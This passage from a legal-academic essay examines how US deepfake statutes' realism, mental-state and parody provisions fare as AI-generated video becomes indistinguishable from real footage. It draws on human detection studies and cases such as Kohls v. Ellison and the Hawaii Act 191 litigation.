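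Their results also suggest that one product line improved quickly. Viewers identified as fake 79% of the clips that an earlier LTX model had made by animating a still image. In *DF26*, they identified 25.2% of such clips made with LTX 2.3, which was released in March 2026. The audiences and subjects were different, so the change in model may not explain the whole drop.

Small alterations to real footage can also be hard to detect. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people reached 75.3% accuracy on a mixture of real and partly faked videos, but they found it hard to spot inpainting, in which software replaces one part of the picture. Players of the Microsoft quiz likewise scored below 50% on inpainted photographs. Such edits leave most of the recording genuine, so viewers have little to notice, even though replacing one object can change what the picture appears to prove.

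### Training, warnings and distrust

Training can help people catch more fakes just by making them more suspicious. The best test of this is *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025), an experiment in which 1,200 Americans received one of five short lessons or none. The most effective lesson described common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, and illustrated each with an AI image. People who took it caught 74.3% of fakes, compared with 61.3% in the untrained group, but they correctly identified 80.0% of real photographs, compared with 84.0%.

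Those averages put d′ at about 1.49 with the lesson and 1.28 without it, while the bias towards answering "real" was 0.09 instead of 0.35. If the lesson had changed only the bias, people would still have caught about 71% of the fakes. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from extra suspicion, and less from better discrimination. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons preserved trust in real images, but their statistical tests were inconclusive and did not rule out a loss of up to nine percentage points. After two weeks, the trained groups no longer did significantly better than the untrained one.

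Rehman and colleagues found the same trade-off with 184 participants. Training on the parts of a face helped people catch more synthetic faces, but they also mistook more real faces for synthetic ones than an untrained group did.

Other experiments show that people can learn to tell synthetic images from real ones. In Gray and colleagues' study, five minutes of instruction about flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth improved performance even when viewers had to choose between two faces, where suspicion alone could not help. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing a few examples raised participants' accuracy from 42.1% to 55.9% on AI images and from 77.5% to 81.9% on real ones, which raises d′ from about 0.56 to 1.06.

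Teaching people to spot visible mistakes can help only while generators still make them. Some detection software did fairly well on the LTX 2.3 clips that volunteers could not distinguish from recordings, so the clips contained traces of their origin that people could not see. Speech may pose a similar problem. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices without making their answers more accurate.

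Seeing AI videos can also make people more doubtful of human-made ones. In a study of 100 people, *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues showed one group videos that were clearly disclosed as AI and another group human-made videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The group that had seen AI videos reported more doubt about whether these later videos were authentic and less confidence in its own judgements. The researchers recorded these reports soon afterwards, so the effect may not last. Some doubt also exists without such exposure. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some participants who watched the unaltered version of a video said it had been digitally altered.

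### How the experiments differ from the legal question

Laboratory scores may overstate how often people notice a fake in ordinary life, because participants in these experiments know that some of the material may be fake and that their task is to find it. People scrolling through a phone usually aren't told to look for fakes. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people who either watched videos normally or tried to detect AI. Those looking for AI searched the picture more actively and spent less effort on each point.

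The missing context could shift the result in the opposite direction. Viewers in the experiments generally see no caption, publisher or replies from other users, any of which might expose a fake or make it more convincing. Most of the video experiments also removed the sound, so viewers couldn't hear the words a politician supposedly spoke or notice any mismatch between voice and lips.

In most of these studies, about half the items were fake. People who expect fewer fakes may answer "real" more readily, even if they are just as able to tell fakes from recordings. A bias measured in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how a voter would react to one clip in a news feed.

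Asking viewers whether an image is real or AI-generated comes close to the indistinguishability wording, but it does not show what they believe about the event, which is what matters under Hawaii's law. Many of the test items showed landscapes, damaged goods or strangers, so viewers were not judging what a known person had done.

Average accuracy does not settle how well the "reasonable person" in a legal definition can detect fakes, because ability varies widely. Individual accuracy in Xue and colleagues' experiment ranged from 22% to 100%. The weakest quarter of participants expected to score 59% but scored 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and scored 82%. Older participants were less accurate but not correspondingly less confident. A court would have to decide whether the reasonable person detects fakes as well as the strongest group, the average participant or the people a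 particular fake was meant to reach.

A lawsuit concerns one clip, and the clip's maker can discard every failed attempt. For *SynthForensics*, a collection of synthetic videos of people, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) inspected each clip and regenerated the rejects until one passed. In paired comparisons, viewers preferred the results to clips from nine existing collections 71% to 77% of the time. A forger who takes similar care could produce a clip much harder to spot than a generator's average output.

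## What happens to the test when everything looks real

If every generator produced clips as convincing as the ones a careful forger now picks out by hand, courts would still have to decide how a reasonable person would react to them. Almost any photorealistic output might satisfy the test. Alternatively, viewers might stop believing unverified recordings, and then hardly any fake would meet a definition that requires a reasonable person to believe it is real. Or judges and juries might stop relying on how the clip looks and consider who posted it, what the caption said and how likely the event was.

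### Every photorealistic output qualifies

Borderline cases for a realism test, such as a clumsy photomontage of a candidate taking a bribe, are becoming rare because someone who once had to paste a head onto a stock photograph can now type a sentence and get a convincing fake. If nearly all such fakes look real, the test would separate photographic images from drawn ones. It would still exclude cartoons, but it would cover hasty work and jokes whose makers had no interest in fooling anyone.

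Satirists would notice the effect first, since they would have to make their pictures less realistic on purpose or switch to drawing to stay outside the definition. If courts infer from a close likeness that viewers would believe a picture, as the federal court in Hawaii did, the test can't protect jokes that fool nobody.

The realism test was never much use for excluding small edits, because a photograph with small edits is still mostly real and looks real. Phone cameras now routinely alter pictures. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, an article in the George Washington Law Review, give the example of night scenes, which a smartphone turns into clear photographs with filters, exposure settings and later processing. A definition that covered all realistic media altered by software would include those photographs. California avoids this by excluding minor changes,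 and Hawaii by requiring that the person depicted did not do what the media shows.

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron opposed a flat ban on deepfakes partly because it would cover routine changes that make digital content clearer. They also thought it would discourage experiments in history, science, art and education. If a definition's realism test excludes nothing, the definition covers nearly as much as such a ban would, and only the law's other conditions, such as falsity, intent or lack of consent, can narrow the law's reach. Some definitions have few limits besides realism. The federal, Texas and Massachusetts laws on sexual images also mention how the image was made, but Mohlin points out that the technologies they list are so broad that realism in effect defines the image.

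All of this assumes that viewers will continue to trust realistic media. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports that several studies suggest a bias towards accepting material as authentic, but it also notes that people may change their expectations as they see more AI-generated content.

### Viewers stop believing

If people came to trust video much less, the same clip could stop meeting a definition that depends on whether a reasonable person would believe it was real. The defendant would argue that sensible people no longer believe unverified videos of politicians, so no reasonable person could have taken this one for a recording.

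A simple calculation shows when that would be true. Let s be the share of synthetic items among the clips that reach a viewer. Let a be the probability that an authentic clip looks real, and q the probability that a synthetic one does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a real-looking clip is authentic is

(1 − s)a / ((1 − s)a + sq)

The figures below are invented for illustration. In them, a is 95% rather than 100% because some genuine recordings don't look real. *Is Seeing Believing?*, for instance, reports experiments in which distortions could make a video less credible.

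| Situation | Synthetic share (s) | Synthetic clips that look real (q) | Chance that a real-looking clip is authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are rare and mostly poor | 10% | 20% | 98% |
| Fakes are rare and convincing | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| Fakes are common and convincing | 60% | 95% | 40% |

Better fakes alone lower the chance that a real-looking clip is authentic only from 98% to 90%, so a sensible viewer would still believe it. The fall to 40% happens because fakes have become common. Once synthetic clips look real as often as authentic ones do, a and q cancel out and the formula reduces to 1 − s. Looking real is then no evidence that a clip is authentic, and the chance depends only on how common fakes are. With the poor fakes in the top row, a real-looking clip is more likely fake than authentic only if synthetic clips make up more than about 83% of the total, but with convincing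 fakes the threshold drops to half.

In the bottom row, a reasonable person who saw a flawless fake would conclude that it was probably fake. If "believe" means "think more likely than not", the clip fails California's and Hawaii's conditions, although it would have met them when fakes were rare. As convincing fakes spread, which is what legislators worried about, these laws would stop covering them. The fakes could still do harm, because a voter who thinks there is a 40% chance that the mayor is closing the hospital may well vote against her.

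The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that a video carries information about an event to the extent that the video is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it did not. Deepfakes make it easier for a video to exist without the event, so all videos carry less information, including genuine ones. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replied that deepfakes may well produce more false positives and still pose a negligible threat. That is plausible while fakes are rare. The share of fakes people see also depends on what they watch. Someone who watches mainly broadcasters' own channels meets fewer fakes than someone who watches clips from strangers. No statute specifies which of these viewers is the reasonable person.

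Some evidence suggests that people already think of themselves as sceptics. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* asked two groups which answer they favoured when they could not decide whether an image was real. Of those who had judged everyday scenes, 70% said they leaned towards "AI-generated", as did 89% of those who had judged more unusual scenes. But the second group recognised only 39.6% of the AI images and accepted 79.4% of the real ones, so they were less suspicious in practice than they said they were. A defendant who relied on surveys of people's own accounts of their scepticism would probably overstate how sceptical they are.

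### The liar's dividend

Distrust also affects genuine recordings. Chesney and Citron predicted that people caught on real video would dismiss it as a deepfake, and that this excuse would become more credible as the public learned more about fakes. They called this advantage the "liar's dividend". The same distrust can help the maker of a fake, who can argue in court that viewers never believed it.

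Donald Trump tried a denial of this kind in 2024, when he falsely claimed that photographs of Kamala Harris's large rally crowds were fake. Vaguer statements can also spread doubt. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated imagery but did not say which images he meant. Fabricated pictures may well have been circulating, but nobody could check his claim without knowing which ones it referred to, and it could cast doubt on real footage too.

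A denial may be useful even if it persuades nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper about international criminal trials, describes a hypothetical commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. The judges may eventually reject this claim, but it may already have delayed the trial and forced both sides into an expensive dispute between experts.

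American courts have so far given little weight to the possibility of fakery alone. Diamantis and colleagues cite an Illinois appeals court that in 2020 refused to treat all recordings as suspect when there was no evidence of tampering, and a Virginia court that took a similar position in 2023. Judges in deepfake cases could reason the same way and hold that a general distrust of video does not show that reasonable people disbelieved a particular clip. The defendant would need more specific evidence, such as an obscure account, an unlikely story or a caption that showed the clip was a joke.

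### From the picture to its source and caption

Diamantis and colleagues expect ordinary viewers to do the same, by learning to ask where they are watching a video, whether they trust its source, whether other sources confirm it and whether its content is too good, bad or bizarre to be true. In their main courtroom example, a woman filming her dog accidentally records a car crash. She has no stake in the lawsuit or other reason to fake the video, and she still has the file on her phone. Jurors can sensibly trust the video without examining it for signs of AI.

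The earlier illustration can include this kind of evidence. In its bottom row, a real-looking clip has a 40% chance of being authentic. If genuine clips are nine times as likely as fakes to appear on an established broadcaster's own channel, finding the clip there raises that chance to 86%. If fakes are four times as likely as genuine clips to come from new anonymous accounts, finding it on one lowers the chance from 40% to 14%. These ratios are also invented, but they show that the same file could satisfy a belief wording on the broadcaster's channel and fail it on an anonymous account.

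Real viewers rely on context, though not always well. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a tweet that used a deepfake to accuse the Sudanese general al-Burhan of orchestrating an attack on civilians. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Another 16.4% accepted the footage but rejected the tweet's account of it. Most of the distrust arose because the tweet clashed with the commenter's politics, so many people reached the right answer for a poor reason. People who comment on a war are not typical viewers, and the reasonable person is supposed to be less partisan than they were. A court would have to work out what such a person would have made of the tweet.

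Forgers can also fake the context. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris has argued that viewers can protect themselves by relying on video from sources they trust. But as Diamantis and colleagues point out, a clip on TikTok could show a fake CNN presenter introducing fake footage. Harris's answer is to go to CNN directly, which works for viewers who do so. A fake like this would easily meet a definition that depends on whether a reasonable person would believe the clip is real. A cruder operation that posted thousands of clips from throwaway accounts might fall outside that definition, because no single clip would convince a reasonable person, even if together they changed what voters thought.

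Judging a clip by its context would help satirists whose audience knows who they are, but it would make their legal position depend on what other people do. If a stranger reposts a satirist's clip without the name or caption, the copy might meet the definition even though the original did not. That seems fair to the stranger, but it is harder on a satirist who could foresee the copying, unless the court considers only the version the satirist published.

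### How the two wordings age

The federal and Texas wording gives the same result when fakes become common, because it does not depend on what viewers conclude. A person who distrusts every video still cannot tell a perfect fake from a recording. In the illustration, raising the synthetic share from 10% to 60% cuts the chance that a real-looking clip is authentic from 90% to 40%, but synthetic clips look real as often as authentic ones in both cases.

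| Change | Effect on belief wording | Effect on indistinguishability wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes improve but stay rare | Covers more | Covers more |
| Convincing fakes become common | May cover less | None |
| Viewers learn to spot a generator's flaws | Covers less | Covers less |
| Viewers judge by source and caption | Depends on where the clip appeared | Little, unless the caption counts as part of the depiction |

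A definition that covers fakes indistinguishable from real recordings can end up covering every photorealistic fake. This is less of a problem in a law limited to intimate images published without consent than in an election law, where the same wording would cover accurate re-enactments and illustrations that nobody misunderstood.

As generators improve, it becomes more important to settle how the wording treats impossible scenes, such as the mayor on the Moon. Better generators will bring such a picture within the definition if a court asks only whether it has the texture, lighting and detail of a photograph, but not if the court asks whether a reasonable person would know that no camera had recorded the scene. The choice affects victims of synthetic sexual images, which Mohlin notes often show people in implausible situations.

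Visible labels raise a similar problem. If a fake carries a banner reading "AI-generated", a viewer can tell it from an ordinary photograph, but not from a genuine photograph with the same banner. However realistic fakes become, it remains unclear whether a court should compare the fake with an unlabelled photograph or a labelled one.

### Whose knowledge counts, and when

After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a faked picture of the student activist Emma González tearing up the US Constitution spread widely online. In the original, she was tearing up a shooting target. Chesney and Citron recount that many people believed the fake even though it was poorly made, the original was already in circulation and journalists exposed the forgery. Under a definition based on what a reasonable person would believe, the picture would have failed almost from the start if that person checks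 surprising pictures before believing them. It might have passed if that person reacts to what is on the screen, at least with viewers who missed the flaws.

The date at which a clip is judged matters as much as the viewer's assumed diligence. A trial may take place years after the clip appeared, when fact-checkers have exposed it and jurors have seen better fakes. A clip that fooled people in 2026 could look crude to a jury in 2029. Judging it by what people know in 2029 would acquit people whose fakes deceived viewers. It could also convict someone whose audience understood the joke at the time, if the public had since forgotten the context.

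Judging a fake by what viewers knew when it was published is the better choice, particularly in criminal cases, because publishers cannot know what viewers will learn later. Phrases such as "would cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe" fit that reading, though they don't require it. Under this rule, someone who shares a notorious fake three years later is publishing it to people who know it is fake, so it may no longer meet a definition based on what viewers would believe. It would still meet a definition that requires it to be indistinguishable from a real recording if viewers could identify it only by remembering the news reports.

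Courts would also have to decide whether to judge realism by a general audience or by the audience the publisher targeted. Suppose a campaign sends a cloned voice message only to older voters. If older people are worse at recognising cloned voices, as they were with AI video in the experiment by Xue and colleagues, a test based on the average adult would let the campaign benefit from choosing people who were easier to fool. A test based on the targeted audience would prevent that where the publisher picked the recipients, but it would be unfair to someone who posted a clip publicly, since they could not know whether it would reach experts or children.

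### Proving what a reasonable person would believe

The clip itself is the obvious evidence, but jurors watch it after hearing the plaintiff say that it is synthetic, which she also has to prove. What people are told about an image changes how they respond to it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that presented real photographs as either authentic or AI-generated. When viewers thought a smile was fake, much of their usual early emotional response to it disappeared, although the photograph was real. Jurors who already know that a clip is synthetic cannot easily react as someone would who came across it unprepared.

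They may also overestimate what an ordinary viewer would have noticed. Pavão suggests that people overrate their own ability to spot AI images because they remember their correct guesses but don't notice when an image fools them. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research on social media that found a marked gap between how well people thought they could recognise AI content and how well they did. A juror with this bias would be too quick to decide that anyone could have spotted the fake.

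A survey could avoid both problems by using people who had not heard about the case. Litigants in American trademark disputes already commission surveys to show whether buyers confuse two brands. In a deepfake case, researchers could show one group the disputed clip as it first appeared, with its caption and account name, and give a second group the same claim in writing without the video. Comparing the groups' answers would show how much of the belief the video caused. This design suits Hawaii's law, which requires that the advertisement "cause" the belief. For the federal wording, researchers would instead show the second group a genuine picture of a similar scene and test whether people called the two pictures real equally often.

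The court would still have to make a legal judgement after such a survey. If 40% of respondents believed the clip, some judges would say that a reasonable person could have believed it, and others would say that most reasonable people did not. Asking "Is this AI?" would also influence the answers by suggesting that the clip might be fake. By the time of trial the clip may be too well known to test, so the researchers might have to use a similar one, and the two sides would argue about whether it was similar enough. Many victims could not afford the survey or the legal dispute over it.

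Perception researchers could testify about how often people mistake a generator's output for recordings, although an average is weak evidence about one carefully chosen clip. Forensic analysts address whether the clip is synthetic at all. If the plaintiff's analyst proves the clip is fake by pointing to an impossible shadow, the defendant can reply that the shadow made it distinguishable from a recording. The answer is that a reasonable person does not examine shadows with an analyst's training or software, but a juror who has just been shown the shadow may find it hard to ignore.

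This evidence may also become scarcer. Diamantis and colleagues use "deepest fakes" for fakes that cost nothing to make and that no examination of their content can distinguish from authentic media. They expect such fakes because developers can use each new detector to train a better generator. For example, generators could defeat a test based on blinking shortly after researchers discovered it. Their account relies on GANs, which have a detector built into their training, but Mohlin describes diffusion models as the current leaders. Developers can train diffusion models against detectors too, but this isn't automatic. Some software also still does fairly well on clips that people cannot recognise as fake.

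If deepest fakes do arrive, Diamantis and colleagues think bans on deepfakes will be "toothless", because no one can punish a fake without first identifying it. But they underestimate their own argument about context. Evidence from outside the picture can help identify a fake, just as it authenticated the video of the car crash. The mayor can testify that she never announced the closure, her colleagues can say where she was that day, and the opponent's computer may contain the prompt that produced the clip. A fake of a private conversation between two people would be much harder to prove, because the plaintiff might have only her word against the defendant's.

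### Common knowledge has moved before

A defender of the realism test can reply that none of this is new. Reasonable-person standards have always moved with common knowledge, and people have adjusted to unreliable media before. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits in which the ghosts of relatives seemed to float above his customers, and experienced photographers who visited his studio could not work out how he did it. In 1881 New York's highest court compared photographs to paintings, since both could help a jury if a witness vouched for them but remained open to doubt. By 1886 a photographic journal was warning readers about "The Photograph as a False Witness". Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, draws on this history to argue that deepfakes are less novel than alarmed commentators suppose, and that social norms about making and sharing recordings do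 much to keep them trustworthy.

Diamantis and colleagues doubt that norms will restrain people who have a strong motive to lie and little chance of being caught, but share the optimism about human judgement. They expect viewers to learn not to believe every video, just as readers learned not to believe everything that strangers wrote on the internet. They see jurors bringing that distrust into court as "the system working as intended".

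This is persuasive for the law of evidence. Sceptical jurors make it harder for a litigant to win with a forged recording, so the standard becomes stricter as forgery becomes easier. But if a statute covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, it covers less as that person grows more sceptical, which benefits whoever made the fake. Trials also have witnesses, cross-examination and time to think, none of which a voter has while scrolling through a phone on the eve of an election.

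The speed of change also makes definitions that depend on belief hard to apply. Diamantis and colleagues think that fakes are multiplying faster than public awareness of them. While that lasts, many people will keep believing convincing fakes, and these definitions will work much as their drafters intended. But a publisher has to decide today whether a clip meets the definition, and the answer depends on how far public awareness has caught up. Courts had decades to settle how far to trust a photograph, but a new video generator can change within months which fakes people can recognise.

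## Intent and knowledge requirements

A realism test measures a clip's effect on viewers, which its publisher cannot control and may misjudge. Most deepfake laws therefore also require that the person who made or shared the clip had a particular state of mind. If nearly every generated clip looks real, the law has to rely more on this requirement to distinguish a hoax from a joke, but most of the mental states that legislators have chosen are poorly suited to making that distinction.

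### Four mental states

A person violates Minnesota's election deepfake law only if they know that an item is a deep fake or act "with reckless disregard about whether" it is one. Recklessness means roughly that the person saw a serious chance that the clip was fake and shared it anyway. Until July 2024, the law also covered anyone who "reasonably should know", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Under that wording, someone who honestly but carelessly believed the clip was real could be convicted.

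What the defendant must know is less clear. Minnesota's definition of a deep fake includes the realism test, so on a literal reading the defendant must know or suspect that a reasonable person would believe the clip. A satirist could admit she knew the clip was synthetic but say she thought nobody would believe it. A court might instead ask only whether she knew that the clip was synthetic and that the event had not happened. The satirist's defence gets harder to believe as lifelike fakes become normal.

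Minnesota law also requires that the person share the deep fake with "intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". This excludes someone who shares a clip to teach a class about fakes, but few people who post about a campaign, since honest campaigners also want to influence the result.

Intent to deceive is narrower, because the person must want to fool viewers. Under Texas's 2019 election law, a video meets the definition of a "deep fake video" only if its creator made it with this intent.

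Hawaii's Act 191 forbids anyone to distribute materially deceptive media recklessly and "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote. Dawn O'Brien, who planned to post AI images of the governor, accepted that she either intended her posts to persuade people not to vote for him or recklessly disregarded the risk that they would. The state argued that the risk requirement limited the law's scope. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii disagreed and found that it made the law vaguer, because speakers had to assess the risk themselves and officials could judge it by their own biases.

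The difficulty with Hawaii's law is the harm it names, not its recklessness standard. The law treats a changed vote as a harm, even though the purpose of campaign speech is to change votes. Criminal law punishes reckless driving without much trouble because everyone agrees that a crash is harmful.

### Texas before and after

Texas law first defined sexual deepfakes by intent, then by realism. The original offence used the same definition as the state's 2019 election law, so it covered only videos "created with the intent to deceive". Mohlin points out that it set no level of realism. An early House version of the 2025 amending bill kept that definition for videos, but the final act replaced it from 1 September 2025.

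| | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Video | Photographs, film, and digital images or video |
| Purpose in making it | To deceive | Irrelevant |
| Realism | Must appear to depict a real person | To a reasonable person, indistinguishable from an authentic depiction |
| Must the event be false? | Yes | Yes |
| State of mind for the offence | Knowingly producing or distributing it | The same |
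| A label saying it is fake | Could help to disprove intent to deceive | No defence |

Unlike the federal wording, the Texas definition also requires the fake to depict "an action that did not occur in reality", so it does not cover a re-enactment of something the person really did.

Suppose a student posts a realistic fake nude of a classmate in a group chat where everybody knows it is fake. He humiliates her without trying to deceive anyone, so he would have had a good defence under the original text, but the amended text covers him. The amended definition no longer covers someone who tries to pass off a crude fake as real and fails because it is crude.

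Other parts of the Texas law still require intent, but to harm rather than to deceive. Threatening to make or distribute a sexual deepfake is now a crime if the person intends to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate someone. A victim who sues must prove that the defendant intended to harm her and that the material did harm her. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act also refers to intended or actual harm. The Texas Legislature's official analysis describes victims' emotional and reputational harm but does not explain why legislators dropped intent to deceive. They probably dropped it because a deepfake can cause this harm without fooling anyone.

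Mohlin applies the original text to Kanye West's 2016 music video *Famous*, which shows nude wax models of celebrities, including Rihanna and Donald Trump, lying in bed together. Mohlin takes the deliberately grainy picture and very lifelike figures as a sign of intent to deceive, and concludes that the video would count as a "deep fake video", and as a crime if even one of the celebrities had not consented. People would not ordinarily call it a deepfake, since no software changed anyone's likeness.

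Realism alone does not establish intent to deceive. Waxwork museums make their figures as lifelike as they can, for visitors who know they are looking at wax. But the original text gave a jury little else by which to judge intent, so the example does show how broadly the offence could apply.

The amended offence probably would not cover *Famous*. A camera might count as "technological means", but the law also requires either sexual conduct, or intimate parts that are computer-generated or belong to another human being. The figures' intimate parts are wax, and lying in a bed is probably not sexual conduct.

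### Realism as evidence of a plan to deceive

The *Famous* figures reportedly took more than six months and more than $750,000 to make, so their realism at least showed that someone badly wanted them to look real. A lifelike image made from a one-sentence prompt is much weaker evidence of what the user wanted, because the software produces lifelike images unless the user asks for another style.

Realism becomes weaker evidence of intent to deceive as convincing fakes become easier to make. Suppose, with invented figures, that when convincing fakes took skill, 80% of people who wanted to deceive produced one, compared with 10% of people who were joking. Deceivers were then eight times as likely as jokers to produce a convincing fake. If modern tools give convincing results to 95% of deceivers and 90% of jokers, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and a jury can infer almost nothing about intent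 from realism.

Prosecutors would need evidence of choices that went beyond accepting the default. The maker might have asked for the grain of security camera footage, cropped out a watermark, invented a news agency for the caption, or told a friend that voters would fall for it. Some of these choices could be innocent, since people also crop pictures to fit a screen. The best evidence is likely to be on the maker's computer, and investigators may not get it until long after the election.

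### From the maker to the people who share the clip

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator who makes parody videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement on YouTube. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called Harris "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls put the word "PARODY" in the title and acknowledged that the sound or visuals were digitally generated or edited. Elon Musk shared the video on X without either notice. The next day Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, reposted Musk's version, also without a label.

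Kohls and Franson challenged Minnesota's deepfake law. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Colloton (2026) ruled for a federal appeals court that Kohls's labelled videos were not deep fakes under the statute but that Franson's unlabelled repost arguably was. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents both challengers, objected in a petition for rehearing that the label was in the title and not in the video itself. Its placement in the title also made the label easy to lose.

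The ruling concerned who could sue, so the court did not decide whether Franson had the state of mind that the crime requires. That question would matter at a trial. For example, two other people might find the unlabelled copy. One believes it is a real advertisement and shares it in outrage. The other, a campaign strategist, knows it began as a joke and posts it as real.

| State of mind | Joking maker | Reposter who believes it | Strategist who knows better |
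|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it is synthetic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intends to deceive | No | No | Yes |
| Intends to injure a candidate or influence the election | Often | Often | Yes |
| Disregards a risk of changing votes | Often | Often | Yes |

Intent to deceive is the only mental state that distinguishes a strategist from a satirist, since satirists often want to affect elections too. Kohls hoped to reduce Harris's chances slightly, according to *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson* (Seaton, Dickey and colleagues, 2025). If he had posted the video without a label and a court had found it realistic enough, Minnesota's mental-state conditions would probably not have protected him. Some legislators may have wanted that result. According to the same brief, the bill's chief author in the Minnesota House argued that satirical pictures of Trump's arrest were still deceptive because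 many people would believe them, even if the maker was joking.

Whose intent a statute considers matters as much as what intent it requires. The Texas phrase "created with the intent to deceive" covers only the maker's intent. A clip made as a joke would therefore never meet the definition, even if a strategist later passed it off as real, while a clip made as a hoax would still meet it when a journalist shared it to expose the hoax. A better statute would consider the intent of each person who publishes the clip, at the time they publish it.

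Someone who reposts a deepfake believing it is real is a harder case. If the definition covers only clips that a reasonable person would take for real, then believing such a clip was reasonable, unless the reposter had seen a label or other warning. Minnesota's former "should know" wording therefore extended liability less than it seemed to.

As fakes become common, courts should not treat sharing a video without checking it as reckless just because everybody knows it could be fake. Prosecutors may argue for this, but it would put almost anyone who shared unverified footage at risk. If Harris's campaign told the believer that this particular clip was fake and gave good reasons, however, he could no longer leave it up and plausibly claim that he had no doubts. But campaigns could send similar warnings about genuine footage, and a cautious person might delete it.

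### Actual malice

Defamation law has long dealt with people who spread falsehoods they believe. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that public officials suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. California's AB 2839 has the same requirement. Actual malice does not depend on spite. Later cases established that failing to check a story does not by itself prove actual malice, and that the speaker must have seriously doubted the story.

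Knowing that a clip is false is different from knowing that it is synthetic. Someone who honestly believes the mayor made a remark, and generates a video of it, knows that the video is synthetic but lacks actual malice about what it shows.

An actual malice requirement protects people who repost a deepfake believing it is real, but it does little for satirists, who always know that the event did not happen. The Babylon Bee, the satirical site that sued with O'Brien, openly says that it publishes things it knows are not literally true. Defamation law protects such jokes through a separate rule, under which a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably interpret it as stating actual facts. The realism test in a deepfake statute is supposed to protect satire in the same way. If a court treats a close likeness as proof that viewers would believe a clip, adding an actual malice requirement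 does not help the satirist.

An actual malice requirement would probably not save an election law on its own either. AB 2839 required malice, and a federal judge still blocked it. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the appeals court that later heard Kohls's case struck down a Minnesota ban on false statements about ballot questions, even though the ban covered only speakers who knew their statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. Seaton and colleagues rely on that decision, which held that citizens, not the government, should monitor falsehood in politics. Minnesota could reply that a forged recording is easier to identify as false than a claim about what a ballot measure would do, and harder for opponents to rebut. That difference is real, but it concerns the kind of speech the law covers, and requiring actual malice does not help establish it.

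### Deception without a recognised harm

Even proof of intent to deceive may not be enough to remove First Amendment protection. Xavier Alvarez deliberately lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, and the Supreme Court still protected him. Fraud differs because it involves a victim who relied on the lie and lost something. The Hawaii court similarly noted that defamation and fraud typically require actual or tangible harm, whereas Act 191 required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk.

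The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions such as perjury, which a witness can commit even if no juror believes the lie, because the law protects the trial itself. A state could make a similar argument about a fake video in which an election official announces the wrong polling date, since anyone who believes it may lose the chance to vote. The harm from a fake that makes a mayor look callous is much harder to show. Viewers have to believe it, care about it and vote differently as a result, and those effects are hard to trace to one clip.

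A law that required intent to deceive, actual malice and proven injury to a particular person would be more likely to survive a court challenge, but it would add little to existing defamation and fraud law. Hawaii's lawyers conceded that much of what Act 191 restricts was already unprotected defamation. Such a law would also miss many flattering fakes. One of the images O'Brien wanted to post showed President Trump endorsing the governor, and a serious version of it could mislead voters without defaming anyone. Proof of injury might also come only after the vote, too late to stop the clip. This is one reason a legislature might prefer to judge makers by the harm they could have foreseen.

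## Parody exceptions and disclaimers

Satirists often want to influence an election as much as political strategists do, so state-of-mind requirements do little to protect parody. Minnesota's election law has no parody exception, on the theory that the realism test already excludes parodies because reasonable people don't believe them. Montana's law expressly exempts satire and parody. California's AB 2839, as first enacted in 2024, exempted them only if they carried a disclaimer worded by the legislature.

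### Minnesota and the theory that nobody believes a parody

The theory comes from defamation law and from *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had printed a mock Campari advertisement, written as an interview, in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would take the interview as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, holding that a public figure cannot recover damages for distress caused by such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

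The Court relied on the jury's finding that the advertisement was not believable, and did not hold that jokes are always protected. The advertisement also carried a small-print warning not to take it seriously, so the Court did not decide whether unlabelled parody that fools people is protected.

In January 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota applied this doctrine to the state's deepfake law. The court defined parody, for constitutional purposes, as speech that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person. Because the statute covers only media that a reasonable person would believe, the court concluded that the statute's definition "categorically excludes constitutional parody".

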